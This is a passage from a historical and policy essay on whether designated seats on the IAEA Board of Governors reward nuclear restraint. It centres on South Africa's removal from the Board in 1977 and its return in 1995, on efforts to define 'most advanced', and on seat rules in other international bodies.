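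Ukraine appears beside South Korea on both lists. Belarus, which also sent its Soviet warheads back to Russia, won an elected seat in 1999, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *IAEA General Conference* (1999). These elected seats would have come through ordinary regional rotation anyway, so they can't count as rewards without some sign that voters had disarmament in mind.

Kazakhstan did not get even an elected seat, because no area group would admit it until 2025. In principle, the Board could still have designated it as one of the ten most advanced states in the world because of its uranium output, since that category doesn't require a state to belong to an area. But uranium output normally helps a state get designated only if it leads its area, as Australia does, and Kazakhstan now shares an area with China and Japan.

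The Board's clearest opportunity to reward disarmament was with Ukraine. The last warheads left Ukrainian territory in June 1996. A year later the Board chose its designated members for 1997-98, including the Netherlands, which had one working power reactor, while Ukraine had more than a dozen. The choice was defensible on technical grounds because the Netherlands enriched uranium and Ukraine did not. But because "most advanced" was undefined, the governors could have ranked Ukraine among the ten if they had wanted to honour its disarmament.

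Ukraine had negotiated over the warheads for about three years. In return for giving them up, it received fuel for its power stations, American money for dismantling the missiles, and security assurances from Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All three were designated members of the Board, but the settlement did not include a seat for Ukraine. Russia broke its assurances in 2014 and invaded on a far larger scale in 2022. When the Board designated Russia again in June 2026, Ukraine and the United Kingdom aligned themselves with the European Union's protest.

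## South Africa's loss and recovery of its seat

Unlike Ukraine, which gave up its warheads and did not get a designated seat, South Africa destroyed its bombs and regained the seat that the Board had taken away in 1977. The Nuclear Museum calls it the only country to have developed nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. If the hope of returning to the Board helped persuade South Africa to disarm, its case would be the best evidence from the IAEA that a seat can reward restraint. The order of events and the reasons other governments gave at each step make this doubtful.

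### A seat for uranium

South Africa joined the agency as a uranium producer. Most of the gold mines around Johannesburg also contain uranium, and Britain and the United States helped get the extraction plants built. Commercial production began in 1952. By 1959, 26 mines were supplying 17 mills, and all the uranium went to Western weapons programmes.

During the drafting of the Statute, South African diplomats got the production of source materials counted towards being "most advanced". Their government's racial policies had already isolated it at the United Nations, so it could not expect the General Conference to elect it to the Board. But the Board alone decided who held the designated seats, and a big uranium producer could hope to keep one indefinitely.

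The clause on uranium mattered most in the early years, when South Africa had little other nuclear technology. Its first research reactor, SAFARI-1, supplied by an American firm, started up in March 1965. Egypt had been running a small Soviet-built reactor since 1961. If reactors alone had counted, Egypt could have claimed to be ahead for nearly four years.

The Board was therefore rewarding South Africa for supplying ore, most of it for other countries' bombs, and required no restraint in return. In the mid-1960s about twenty members declared apartheid incompatible with IAEA membership. American and British diplomats helped defeat the early attempts to remove South Africa, which insisted that the agency was a technical body with no business judging a member's domestic policies.

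South Africa's technical claim to a seat grew much stronger in July 1970, when Prime Minister John Vorster announced that the country's scientists had found their own way to enrich uranium. Construction of a pilot plant began the next year. Vorster said the work was peaceful and that he was willing to discuss joining the NPT, but his government stayed out of the treaty and kept the plant outside safeguards. The plant added to South Africa's case for designation under Article VI, but it later made the uranium for the country's bombs.

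### The resolution of 1976

The General Conference met in Rio de Janeiro in September 1976, three months after police fired on schoolchildren in Soweto. Twenty-four members proposed a resolution asking the Board to review South Africa's yearly designation and report back in 1977.

In the text contained in the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), the sponsors cited the United Nations' condemnation of apartheid and South Africa's violation of the principles of the UN Charter. They argued that the apartheid government had no claim to represent Africa's interests in the agency, since there was "no form of co-operation whatsoever" between South Africa and the rest of the continent in the peaceful uses of atomic energy. They did not mention nuclear weapons, the pilot plant or the NPT.

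Only the point about cooperation concerned the agency's own work, and it was a little unfair. South Africa had shared almost nothing with its neighbours, but most African governments were boycotting it and would have refused its help.

In the debate, Zaire's delegate spoke of "thinly veiled threats of nuclear blackmail" by Vorster and wanted the agency to ensure that South Africa did not use foreign assistance for military purposes. He welcomed reports that South Africa would put its enrichment plants under safeguards and urged it to join the NPT as well. But he objected to its Board seat because of apartheid. According to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-First Plenary Meeting* (1977), he said that the agency was giving apartheid an "air of respectability" by treating South Africa as a permanent member for Africa.

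Zaire's delegate was arguing about status. He thought the seat improved the government's standing, and that the other members were responsible because they kept giving South Africa the seat. He was not complaining about how South Africa had voted on the Board or what it had learned there.

South Africa replied with a legal argument. In the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), which the president circulated on the day of the decision, the delegate called the Board's mandate "absolutely clear" and quoted Article VI's test of technical advancement. On this view, a government's domestic policies and its popularity among its neighbours were irrelevant.

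The Conference adopted the resolution without a vote, although some members had reservations. The Conference could not take the seat away itself, because only the Board designates members.

### The Board chooses Egypt

In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt as the most advanced member in Africa, after Western governors tried and failed to reach a consensus that would let South Africa keep its seat. Accounts of the vote differ slightly. One records 19 governors in favour and 12 against, with Chile and Japan abstaining. Another, often repeated, records 19 to 13 with one abstention. Both account for 33 of the 34 governors and give Egypt a comfortable majority.

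Egypt and South Africa were on the Board, so both rivals could vote on the outcome. The Conference had elected Egypt to a floating seat, by 67 votes out of 69, on the same day in 1976 that it passed its resolution.

The decision is very hard to defend as a judgement about technology. Egypt still had only one small research reactor, of two megawatts. South Africa had a reactor ten times as powerful, an enrichment plant, two large power reactors on order and one of the world's biggest uranium industries. Even if the governors had disregarded uranium, South Africa would have been well ahead.

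The critics' better argument was that a member designated for Africa should be able to speak for Africa. The Statute also requires the agency to act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the United Nations, which apartheid plainly violated. But that provision is about how the agency carries out its work and does not change the test for a seat. South Africa had the stronger case on the wording of Article VI, though its opponents had the stronger moral case. 19 governors could act on that moral case because the Statute neither defined "most advanced" nor required the Board to give reasons.

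They also chose a route that needed only a simple majority. Suspension under Article XIX would have required persistent violations, a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds vote in the General Conference. South Africa's racial laws did not obviously violate the Statute or any agreement with the agency. Its unsafeguarded enrichment plant was not a violation, because South Africa had never promised to put it under safeguards.

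Egypt's promotion left its floating seat empty with a year left in the term, so in September 1977 the Conference elected twelve members instead of the usual eleven. Senegal took the extra seat with 75 of the 76 valid votes. The Statute fixes an elected term at two years, so the IAEA officially elected Senegal until 1979. But the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978) shows that Senegal agreed to leave after one year so that the seat would become vacant on schedule.

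Africa had six governors both before and after the change, but the African group, which did not include South Africa, went from five to six. Zaire's delegate welcomed the replacement during the Conference's general debate while also supporting more elected seats for Africa. He said the "delicate balance" on the Board had once been between East and West and now had to be between North and South. For him, at least, removing South Africa was partly a way to correct Africa's share of the seats.

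### The credentials vote of 1979

South Africa remained a member of the agency, and its opponents next tried to keep it out of the General Conference by challenging its credentials, the documents that show who may speak for a government. IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (1977) records an early attempt. Nigeria argued that the credentials check should also consider whether a member followed the Statute's principles, while the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany and Japan wanted to check only whether the papers were in order. The Conference accepted South Africa's credentials that year.

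In the same discussion the Soviet Union, supported by Hungary, also rejected the credentials of Chile's military government and of South Korea. Almost everyone on the committee condemned apartheid, but they did not agree about Chile or South Korea. A government that doubted the method could point out how quickly other targets had appeared. East Germany had already said at the 1976 Conference, according to the IAEA's record, that Chile should not receive technical assistance. That may help explain why Chile abstained when the Board voted on South Africa the following June, if the account that reports its abstention is correct.

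Nigeria tried again in New Delhi in December 1979. The General Committee, which examined the credentials, backed Nigeria by seven votes to six, with one abstention. The Conference then voted 49 to 24, with nine abstentions, to exclude the South African delegation.

According to IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980), the Director General, Sigvard Eklund, asked to speak before the vote. He reminded delegates that the agency had inspected South Africa's only operating reactor since 1965 and would inspect the two power reactors when they opened. South Africa had promised to report its exports of nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons, and had begun talks about safeguards on a commercial enrichment plant it planned to build. These talks did not cover the pilot plant, but Eklund thought South Africa might still join the NPT, which would bring everything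 under inspection. He had visited the country twice with that aim.

Pakistan's delegate rejected this reasoning, saying that sparing a government so that it would meet its obligations would be "acquiescence in blackmail". This is a variant of the threat-to-build objection, because South Africa would have escaped a penalty by leaving its nuclear plans in doubt. The United States, speaking later, sided with Eklund, arguing that excluding South Africa would make it harder to persuade the country to accept safeguards.

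Finland objected to the procedure. Its delegate said that rejecting credentials amounted to suspending a member, which the Conference could do only under Article XIX. South Africa's opponents had enough votes for a suspension, since 49 out of 73 is just over two thirds, but they had neither a recommendation from the Board nor a clear violation to base it on.

By this time suspicion of a weapons programme was widespread. In August 1977, two months after the Board chose Egypt, a Soviet satellite had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that resembled a nuclear explosion, and experts still disagree about its cause. Egypt's delegate told the New Delhi meeting that South Africa had "the ambition to acquire nuclear weapons" and that this conflicted with the Statute's principles.

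Yet almost all the other speakers who gave a reason for excluding South Africa cited only apartheid. Sudan's delegate, explaining the loss of the Board seat, said that South Africa had set itself against all of Africa and was unfit to represent it permanently. India also supported the exclusion, and the meeting's Indian president, Homi Sethna, had run his country's atomic energy programme when India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. India had kept its designated seat, so the members were punishing South Africa for apartheid rather than for what it had in common with India.

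### Bombs and sanctions

South Africa's weapons programme was well under way before the Board acted. In 1974 Vorster approved a nuclear explosive, supposedly for civil engineering, and workers then drilled test shafts in the Kalahari. After the Soviet Union discovered the site, Western governments pressed him to abandon it. In 1978 his government adopted a strategy that treated the bomb as a deterrent, and in late 1979 South Africa completed its first device with a core of highly enriched uranium.

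| Date | At the IAEA | In the weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | South Africa holds the designated seat | Work on the pilot enrichment plant begins |
| 1974 | Still designated | Vorster approves a nuclear explosive |
| September 1976 | General Conference asks for a review | Test site in preparation |
| June 1977 | Board designates Egypt | Pilot plant in full operation since March |
| August 1977 | Last weeks on the Board | Soviet satellite finds the test site |
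| December 1979 | Conference rejects credentials | First complete device |
| 1985 | Conference calls for an end to nuclear cooperation | Government sets a limit of seven bombs |
| 1987 | Board recommends suspension | South Africa offers talks on the NPT and keeps building |
| 1989-91 | Egypt still designated | Government ends the programme, dismantles six bombs and joins the NPT |
| 1993 | Inspectors verify the dismantling | President de Klerk reveals the programme |
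| 1995 | South Africa returns to the Board | None |

During the 1980s the agency paid more attention to South Africa's nuclear activities. In 1985 the General Conference called on members to end all nuclear cooperation with South Africa, and it repeatedly demanded that the country put all its plants under safeguards. In 1986 it asked the Board to consider South Africa's nuclear capabilities. The Board did so in June 1987, as a United Nations report recounts, and then recommended that the Conference suspend South Africa's membership rights.

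On 21 September 1987, the day the Conference opened, President P. W. Botha announced that South Africa was ready to negotiate about joining the NPT and hoped to sign it soon. The delegates postponed the suspension, and did so again in 1988. This time the threat of a penalty at the IAEA clearly influenced South Africa's public statements, but it had much less effect on the weapons programme, since the country kept making bombs until 1989.

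The 1987 threat differed from the earlier penalties because South Africa could reduce it by moving towards the NPT. But the threat applied to its membership rights as a whole. South Africa had lost its Board seat ten years earlier, and nobody was offering to return it in exchange for signing the treaty.

### Dismantlement and return

F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ended the weapons programme within months. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, without telling anyone that the bombs had existed. De Klerk disclosed them to parliament in March 1993 and invited the IAEA to examine what was left. According to NonproArchive's *South Africa* (2023), South Africa said it had already destroyed the weapons components, drawings and software. Inspectors confirmed the end of the programme that year.

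South Africa would have had an excellent case for a seat from the middle of 1991 if the Board had been rewarding restraint, and a stronger one after the inspections of 1993. It had given up its nuclear arsenal, opened its records and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. It was also still as far ahead of Egypt technically as before. But Egypt kept the seat, and the Conference did not ask the Board to reconsider until September 1994, five months after the election that brought Nelson Mandela to power.

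The new foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, argued South Africa's case for a seat to that Conference on the grounds of democracy, disarmament and technology. In the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1994), he said the country had lost its designation "owing to the unacceptability of the apartheid regime" and was ready to play a full part in every organ of the agency. He dated the loss to 1976, the year of the resolution. He said South Africa was the only country to have voluntarily ended its weapons programme and destroyed the weapons, and that its nuclear industry included uranium mines, a power station and the leading isotope business in Africa.

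The resolution, which South Africa had submitted on behalf of the African group, mentioned two of these. IAEA's *The Participation of South Africa in the Activities* (1994) shows that the resolution noted the dismantled weapons programme, as a contribution to a nuclear-weapon-free Africa, and the new government representing all South Africans. It asked the Board to review the designation in light of these developments. This was the closest the members had come to naming disarmament as a reason for a Board seat.

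The speeches suggest that the end of apartheid mattered more than the end of the weapons programme. Seven delegates spoke before the vote, and according to the IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1994), only Ecuador's welcomed the end of nuclear weapons production. Tunisia, introducing the resolution for the African group, wanted to make sure that "all political consequences of apartheid were eradicated". Nigeria and India recalled their long campaigns against apartheid. But just beforehand the group had brought a separate resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free Africa, which South Africa had introduced by pointing out that Africa was the only continent to have reversed a weapons programme. Some delegates may have thought that the subject had already been covered.

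The Conference adopted the resolution without a vote. Several speakers thanked Egypt, which had held the seat for 17 years and was about to lose it to South Africa, the country it had replaced. The same morning, members voted 44 to 5, with 31 abstentions, to postpone a Philippine proposal to make the Board's designations more transparent. South Korea, which abstained, called the process "obsolete". The Board could therefore restore South Africa the same way it had removed it, without explaining how it had compared South Africa with Egypt.

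South Africa returned to the Board in 1995. Its governor was Abdul Minty, who as an exile in Britain had spent years campaigning for a complete end to nuclear cooperation with the apartheid government. He later made his case for becoming the agency's Director General in *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*. The African Union supported his candidacy, but he did not win.

South Africa has held Africa's designated seat ever since. In *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, its foreign ministry, DIRCO, attributes the seat to the country's advanced nuclear infrastructure and does not connect it to disarmament. That explanation is correct under Article VI, though the same infrastructure had not been enough to keep the seat in 1977.

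In 2016 the Board elected South Africa's governor, Tebogo Seokolo, as its chair by acclamation, according to the IAEA's *Ambassador Tebogo Seokolo of South Africa Takes Over as New Chairman* (2016). *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016), from the government news service SAnews, reports that South Africa had last held the post in 1959. The foreign minister called the election an affirmation of her country's leadership on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. Her government evidently values the recognition. But India chaired the Board twenty years after its first nuclear explosion, so disarmament is not a condition for the post.

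### Whether the seat affected the bomb

South Africa built its bombs after losing its seat, and its delegates had predicted that no good would come of the removal. In New Delhi they said that the agency kept urging South Africa to cooperate on safeguards while excluding it from the place where it could do so. The complaint is plausible, because the IAEA was one of the few international bodies in which the apartheid government still had influence, and a state that has already lost its seat has less to lose by defying the other members.

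The important decisions came too early for this explanation to hold. By June 1977 South Africa had a working enrichment plant outside safeguards, an approved explosive and a test site. The purpose later changed from a supposedly peaceful device to a deterrent. Isolation probably contributed to that change, but losing the Board seat was a small part of that isolation. In the same period the United States was withholding reactor fuel, and in November 1977 the UN Security Council imposed a compulsory arms embargo.

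South Africa was also less isolated than its government claimed. In *South Africa and Nuclear Order*, Vaughan (2021) examines isolation as a rationale for the bomb and its limits, including tacit American consent and continued nuclear assistance from abroad. French and German organisations had discussed enrichment with South Africa in the 1970s, and a French group built its power station. Since South Africa could still get so much help from abroad, the vote to remove it from the board did not drive it to build the bomb.

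Eklund's worry about safeguards is harder to dismiss. South Africa did not leave the agency after 1979, as North Korea would in 1994, and inspectors continued to visit SAFARI-1 and later the new power reactors. But talks about the larger enrichment plant continued through the 1980s without an agreement, and no inspector saw the pilot plant until after South Africa joined the NPT. The government had refused to open that plant while it was still on the Board, so there is little reason to think that keeping the seat would have changed its mind.

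Changes in South Africa's security fit the weapons programme's history much better. South Africa lost friendly neighbours when Portugal withdrew from Angola and Mozambique in 1975, and Cuban troops arrived in Angola the same year with Soviet support. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw them. Namibia, which South Africa had ruled, became independent in March 1990, and by then the Cold War was ending. *South Africa's SAFARI* (van Wyk, 2013) also describes the end of the weapons programme as coinciding with the end of these regional wars and the transition to democracy.

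De Klerk gave much the same explanation in 1993, saying the bomb had become superfluous once the threat from the Soviet Union and its allies receded. Some analysts suspect that the white government disarmed because it did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. Neither explanation depends on the Board. In the condition for accepting a seat in return for restraint, F, the value of what South Africa would forgo, fell so far that the state no longer needed much of a reward.

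But de Klerk also said that the weapons had become an obstacle to South Africa's international relations, so the prospect of regaining the seat may have been part of the motive. His government wanted trade, investment and normal diplomacy. On the day South Africa joined the NPT, President George H. W. Bush lifted most American economic sanctions, citing progress in dismantling apartheid. Both steps were part of South Africa's return to respectability, as was membership of international bodies.

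The Board seat can have played only a minor part in South Africa's decision to disarm. Other governments had taken the seat away over apartheid, so South Africa could not regain it by disarming alone. The seat's status (S) and practical value (M) therefore gave it almost no reason to give up the bomb, however much it wanted to return. Between 1991 and 1994 it had disarmed but did not yet have a representative government, and it stayed off the Board. De Klerk may have expected South Africa to regain the seat once he had negotiated an end to white rule, but that made the seat a possible reward for the political settlement, which he could have expected whether or not he gave up the bombs first.

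The IAEA's sanctions may have done more to weaken apartheid than to curb South Africa's nuclear weapons program. In 1994, Nzo thanked the agency for resolutions that he believed had helped to end white rule. He had reason to be polite, since he was asking for his country's place back. The agency's votes were a very small part of the pressure on South Africa, but they were aimed at apartheid, which did eventually end.

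In 1996, in an exchange that Mayhew describes, Morocco held up South Africa's return to the Board as an example for Israel. Morocco was recommending better relations with neighbours rather than disarmament, even though Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons and South Africa had just given up its own. Better relations with neighbours are closer than disarmament to the reason South Africa regained its seat.

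## Whether conduct can be written into a seat rule

The Board took South Africa's seat away and later gave it back without defining "most advanced". A rule meant to reward restraint would need clearer terms, because a government cannot set out to earn a seat if it doesn't know what counts. IAEA members have tried several times since 1969 to define technical advancement, which ought to be easier to measure than conduct, but have never adopted a definition.

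### Single measures

Belgium argued in 1969 that general technical advancement was not enough of a test. Mayhew describes Belgium's plan for three kinds of seat. The first would depend on a country's installed nuclear generating capacity, and the second on its fuel-cycle activity, such as enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. The third was for countries with "manifold interests" in nuclear technology, a phrase that could have applied to almost any country.

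Spain's 1982 formula used only generating capacity at the end of the previous year. This measure is easy to check but leaves out uranium, enrichment and research. Australia, a designated member, had no power reactors. Spain also wanted to merge Australia's area with the Far East, where Australia would have had to compete with Japan and South Korea. Spain expected 20 states to qualify for designation in 1983 and 23 by 1987, although the Board then had only 12 designated seats. With so many places, fewer governments would have lost their seats under a strict ranking.

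In 1988 a working group chaired by Brazil considered six ways of dividing Board seats among the areas, each of which would have produced a very different Board. The criteria were number of member states, population, nuclear power, nuclear research, production of source materials, and assessed contributions to the budget.

In 1977, when the Board had 34 seats, allocating them in proportion to each area's number of member states would have given Africa nearly eight instead of about five, and North America fewer than one instead of two. Allocating them in proportion to contributions would have given North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe at least 27 seats between them instead of 14. By population, China and India alone could have claimed more than a third of the Board in 1988. Allocating seats by nuclear power would have given Africa almost none, since its only two power reactors were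 in South Africa. Allocating them by uranium production would have given it many more, because Niger, Namibia and South Africa were all large producers.

The group concluded in its report that the exercise showed "the futility of adopting any single factor" as a touchstone for the ideal Board. This is hard to dispute, but people can only judge a formula against an ideal Board if they already know what one looks like, and the members disagreed about that too. The General Conference responded, in the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1988), by asking for another working group.

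Three years later, according to the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1991), one participant in these talks warned that nuclear power was no longer a viable option for a number of countries. Members might therefore decide that being advanced in nuclear technology was irrelevant to who should sit on the Board.

### A points system

Combining several measures requires weights. In 1989 three assessors, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, proposed some, building on a 1977 assessment by Goldschmidt, the French governor, and two colleagues. Belgium later circulated the 1989 scheme, and the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) reprints it. Each country would get a mark of up to 7 under each of seven headings, and the assessors would multiply each mark by a weight.

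| Heading | Weight | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power and industry | 7 | 49 |
| Fuel cycle | 7 | 49 |
| Safety and radiation protection | 5 | 35 |
| Nuclear research | 5 | 35 |
| International collaboration | 3 | 21 |
| Other uses, such as medicine and farming | 3 | 21 |
| Natural uranium | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 31 | 217 |

Uranium, for which Belgium had claimed seats as of right in 1956, now counted for 3% of the total points. Conduct counted for less and appeared only under international collaboration, where one of four items was a country's "technical contribution" to safeguards and the aims of non-proliferation. If the four items had equal weight, this one was worth about 5 of the 217 points. A country that did nothing for non-proliferation could make up those points with one extra mark for its fuel cycle, which included enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies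 most useful for making a bomb.

The scheme refers to countries competing for designation but does not name them. Since the 1977 assessors came from France, West Germany and Britain, they were probably comparing candidates for the fourth West European seat. Under the guidelines, assessors were to treat countries with nearly the same score as equal, which would have given a technical justification for the rotation among smaller West European states.

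### Agreement on criteria but not on weights

In 1994 the IAEA collected written comments on Article VI, printed in *Article VI of the Statute* (1994). Many governments recommended tests that would have helped them. Ukraine stressed the level of nuclear power development and pointed to its 14 reactors. South Korea wanted the Board to look at the design, construction and operation of power plants. India listed the fuel cycle, the number of nuclear facilities and trained staff, and added population as a factor for membership in general. Pakistan asked for at least two designated seats in every area, which would probably have given it a seat alongside India.

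France preferred to leave the term undefined. Its representative told the Board that September that nobody could assess advancement by counting megawatts, and that trying to define the concept might bring "unexpected results, or disputed results". The IAEA published the debate as an addendum to its *Article VI of the Statute* (1994). France would have scored near the top on almost any measure of nuclear technology, so it was not protecting a weak claim. Finland's ambassador, who chaired the working group, called the question political and "hardly amenable to purely mathematical solution".

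The Board set up its expert group on criteria in June 1995. By 1997 the group had listed dozens of indicators under seven headings, which the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) prints in full. For nuclear power alone, the indicators included total capacity, capacity per head and nuclear energy's share of a country's output. Large countries tend to do best on total capacity, and some small ones on the other two.

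A government could accept such a list without giving up anything, since the list would include something it did well. Weights were harder to agree on because they decide who is ahead. Suppose one country earns 7 marks for power production and 2 for its fuel cycle, while another earns 3 and 6. If both categories have a weight of 7, each country scores 63. If power production has a weight of 8 and the fuel cycle 6, the first country wins by 68 to 60, and with the weights reversed it loses by 58 to 66. Ukraine, strong in reactors, and the Netherlands, strong in enrichment, differed in much this way.

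### The package of 1997

The Board's chair proposed that the Board use the list as a set of guidelines, without weights. He did not think agreement on weights was "absolutely necessary or perhaps even possible". His proposal also allocated every member state to an area and called for a new Board of 41 members.

His plan abolished the ten worldwide places and divided 17 designated seats among the areas in advance. Western Europe would have four and the Far East three. North America, Latin America, Eastern Europe, and the Middle East and South Asia would have two each. Africa would have one, as would the combined area of South East Asia and the Pacific. The Board would therefore compare states only with others in the same area.

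The extra seats also had obvious candidates. The Board could have designated both Argentina and Brazil in Latin America, while Ukraine, Pakistan and South Korea were strong contenders in their areas. The plan gave most of the rivals a seat, so the Board would have had much less need to rank them exactly. It would still have had to choose between South Africa and Egypt.

A further memorandum added the condition that Israel declare, before the Board adopted the package, that it intended to work within the Middle East and South Asia group. The Board would treat the declaration as an undertaking not to seek a seat for four years after the package took effect. This was a kind of promise of restraint, but it concerned the seat rather than nuclear weapons.

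Canada submitted the amendment that the package needed. The African Group answered with its own text, which would have given Africa a second designated seat, and Morocco had a third version. The General Conference endorsed none of them. The guidelines failed too, because the chair had made every part of the package depend on the amendment. The Board could have adopted the guidelines separately, since Article VI already left it to judge who was most advanced.

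### Conduct on the list

The last of the seven headings was "Safeguards and Non-Proliferation". The experts put a question mark beside it because members disagreed about whether it belonged there. It had six indicators:

- membership of the NPT
- a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a country's nuclear material
- membership of a treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone
- adherence to the export guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries
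- commitment to promoting peaceful nuclear energy
- commitment to universal nuclear disarmament

The experts also rated how easily the Board could assess each indicator, and thought only the two commitments would be difficult. The other four could be answered yes or no, or graded in some other way, which made them simpler to assess than several of the technical items. In mid-1997 Australia would have met all four, Japan three, the United States two and India none. Getting governments to agree that conduct should count was therefore harder than measuring it.

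These indicators mostly record which agreements a country has joined, and a country with no nuclear industry can join them all. They come much closer to measuring restraint when used to choose among the most advanced states, which could build a weapon if they wanted to. Adding conduct to a list of technical criteria also avoids having to find a seat for every unarmed country.

Several governments had asked for something similar in 1994 and 1995. Mexico wanted designation to take account of support for denuclearised regions and non-proliferation. In February 1994, Egypt proposed considering a state's contribution to peace, its accession to the NPT and "the importance of its political role in its geographical region". Egypt still held Africa's designated seat, and regional influence was the criterion most likely to help it against South Africa.

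The Philippines went furthest in tying seats to conduct. Its ambassador wrote in April 1995 that only countries in the NPT or a comparable arrangement should sit on the Board. The head of its nuclear research institute added that the ability to make nuclear weapons should not count as advancement, because the agency dealt with peaceful uses. His notes also said that a country "is not considered advanced" if it does not comply with agreements such as the NPT. That definition would have made conduct part of the meaning of "advanced", so the Board could have applied it without amending Article VI. But it stretches the word considerably, because breaking a treaty does not make a country worse at building reactors.

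France and the United Kingdom took a milder position, each writing in 1994 that Board members must support the agency's objectives. Both treated this as an existing requirement, though Article VI does not contain it. Neither explained how the Board would test a state's support or what would happen if that support lapsed.

One proposal in 1995 came close to giving Ukraine a seat by name. It would have added two worldwide places and one floating designated seat, with a gentlemen's agreement that the two places would go to South Korea and Ukraine. Five delegations supported it. Ukraine had agreed in January 1994 to give up its Soviet warheads, but it evidently did not expect disarmament to help its claim, because in its letter to the agency that June it mentioned its reactors and the Chernobyl disaster, not the warheads.

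### Seat rules in other organisations

Italy suggested in 1994 that the IAEA might borrow the approach of the new chemical weapons organisation, one of several bodies that give extra weight to states with the most capacity in their field. The rules below come from those bodies' founding treaties, as amended.

| Organisation | Council seats | Seats that depend on capacity | Who fills them | Term |
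|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 35 | 13, for advancement in atomic technology | Outgoing Board | 1 year |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | 28 for governments | 10, for states of "chief industrial importance" | Governing Body, with appeal to the Conference | Until the list changes |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 36 | One group for importance in air transport, another for providing navigation facilities | Assembly | 3 years |
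| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | 40 | 10 for providing shipping services, 10 for seaborne trade | Assembly | 2 years |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 41 | 16, for the most significant chemical industries in each region | Regional groups propose, Conference elects | 2 years |
| Test-ban organisation (treaty not in force) | 51 | At least 20, for relevant nuclear capabilities | Regional groups propose, Conference elects | 2 years |

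The ILO faced the IAEA's problem of how to weight different measures decades earlier. The peace treaty of 1919 reserved eight government seats for the states of chief industrial importance, and the organisers of the first conference used seven measures to draw up a list of those states. Some measures were totals, such as the size of the industrial workforce, and others were ratios, such as engine power per head. The list left out India, which was under British rule but had its own ILO membership. India did well on totals because of its large workforce and railway network, but badly on ratios.

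India appealed to the Council of the League of Nations, which made the final decision on the ILO's list, and in 1922 the Council included it. This was possible because India knew which measures had been used against it and could take its case to a body other than the one that had left it out. Today the ILO's Governing Body must have an impartial committee consider any question about the list, and a state can appeal to the whole Conference. The IAEA neither tells states which measures it used nor lets them appeal to another body.

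Even so, the ILO's reserved seats have been hard to abolish. A 1986 amendment would abolish them, but it needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including at least five of the ten states that hold the seats. It had not entered into force by 2025.

The OPCW weighs industry because its inspectors visit chemical plants. Under its treaty, the regions must rely on internationally published data, though they may also consider other regional factors. Under the test-ban treaty, each region may consider how many monitoring stations a country hosts, its expertise in monitoring and its payments to the budget. Hosting stations helps others detect nuclear tests, so this rule directly rewards one form of good conduct.

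Both treaties also make restraint a condition of joining. Every OPCW member has renounced chemical weapons, and every party to the test-ban treaty would have renounced nuclear explosions. Their capacity seats can therefore go only to states that have made those commitments, while the IAEA can designate India, which has made no comparable commitment on nuclear weapons.

The OPCW can also suspend the rights of a member that breaks the treaty. In response to Syria's use of chemical weapons, its Conference voted in April 2021 to suspend several of Syria's rights, including the right to stand for the Executive Council, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions. This rule ties council seats to conduct, but only by punishing violations. Complying with the treaty does not strengthen a state's claim to a seat.

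### Article 23 of the UN Charter

Egypt had modelled its proposal on Article 23 of the United Nations Charter, the best-known rule under which voters are meant to reward good conduct. When the General Assembly elects the Security Council's ten non-permanent members, it is supposed to consider "in the first instance" what states have contributed to peace and to the UN's other purposes, and then equitable geographical distribution.

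In practice geography comes first. Since the 1960s the Assembly has divided the ten seats among regions, and the regional groups often agree on only as many candidates as there are seats. The Assembly does not score contributions or require candidates to prove them. Nepal and Bangladesh have been among the largest suppliers of UN peacekeepers for decades, yet each has served only two terms. Japan, which has sent few troops but paid a large share of the budget, has served twelve.

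Axel Dreher, James Vreeland and two co-authors examined elections from 1970 to 2005 in *The Determinants of Election to the United Nations Security Council* (2014). They found that the results looked like a compromise between giving every country its turn and letting populous countries serve more often. Involvement in warfare lowered a country's chances, so voters seem to have given some weight to bad conduct, though a good record did not guarantee a seat.

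Conduct has counted most when voters had another candidate to choose. In 2000 the African group endorsed Sudan, which was under UN sanctions, but the United States campaigned against it and the Assembly chose Mauritius. Belarus was the only candidate for the East European seat for 2024-25 until Slovenia entered the race in December 2021. After Belarus let Russia invade Ukraine from its territory, it lost to Slovenia by 153 votes to 38.

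Libya's election to the UN Security Council in 2007 is the nearest thing to a reward for nuclear restraint. Libya had given up its secret weapons programme in December 2003, and the United States, which had worked against its earlier candidacies, did not oppose this one. But Libya had also settled the dispute over the Lockerbie bombing, and it ran without a rival as one of Africa's agreed candidates. Disarmament helped to remove an obstacle to its election but was not the reason for it.

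Article 23 also applies only on the day of the vote. The Assembly elected Rwanda to the Security Council in 1993, and Rwanda's government held the seat in 1994 while organising a genocide. The UN's Human Rights Council, established in 2006, has a stronger rule. Voters must consider a candidate's contribution to human rights, and the Assembly can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote for gross and systematic violations. It suspended Russia in April 2022 by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions.

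### Russia's lost elections

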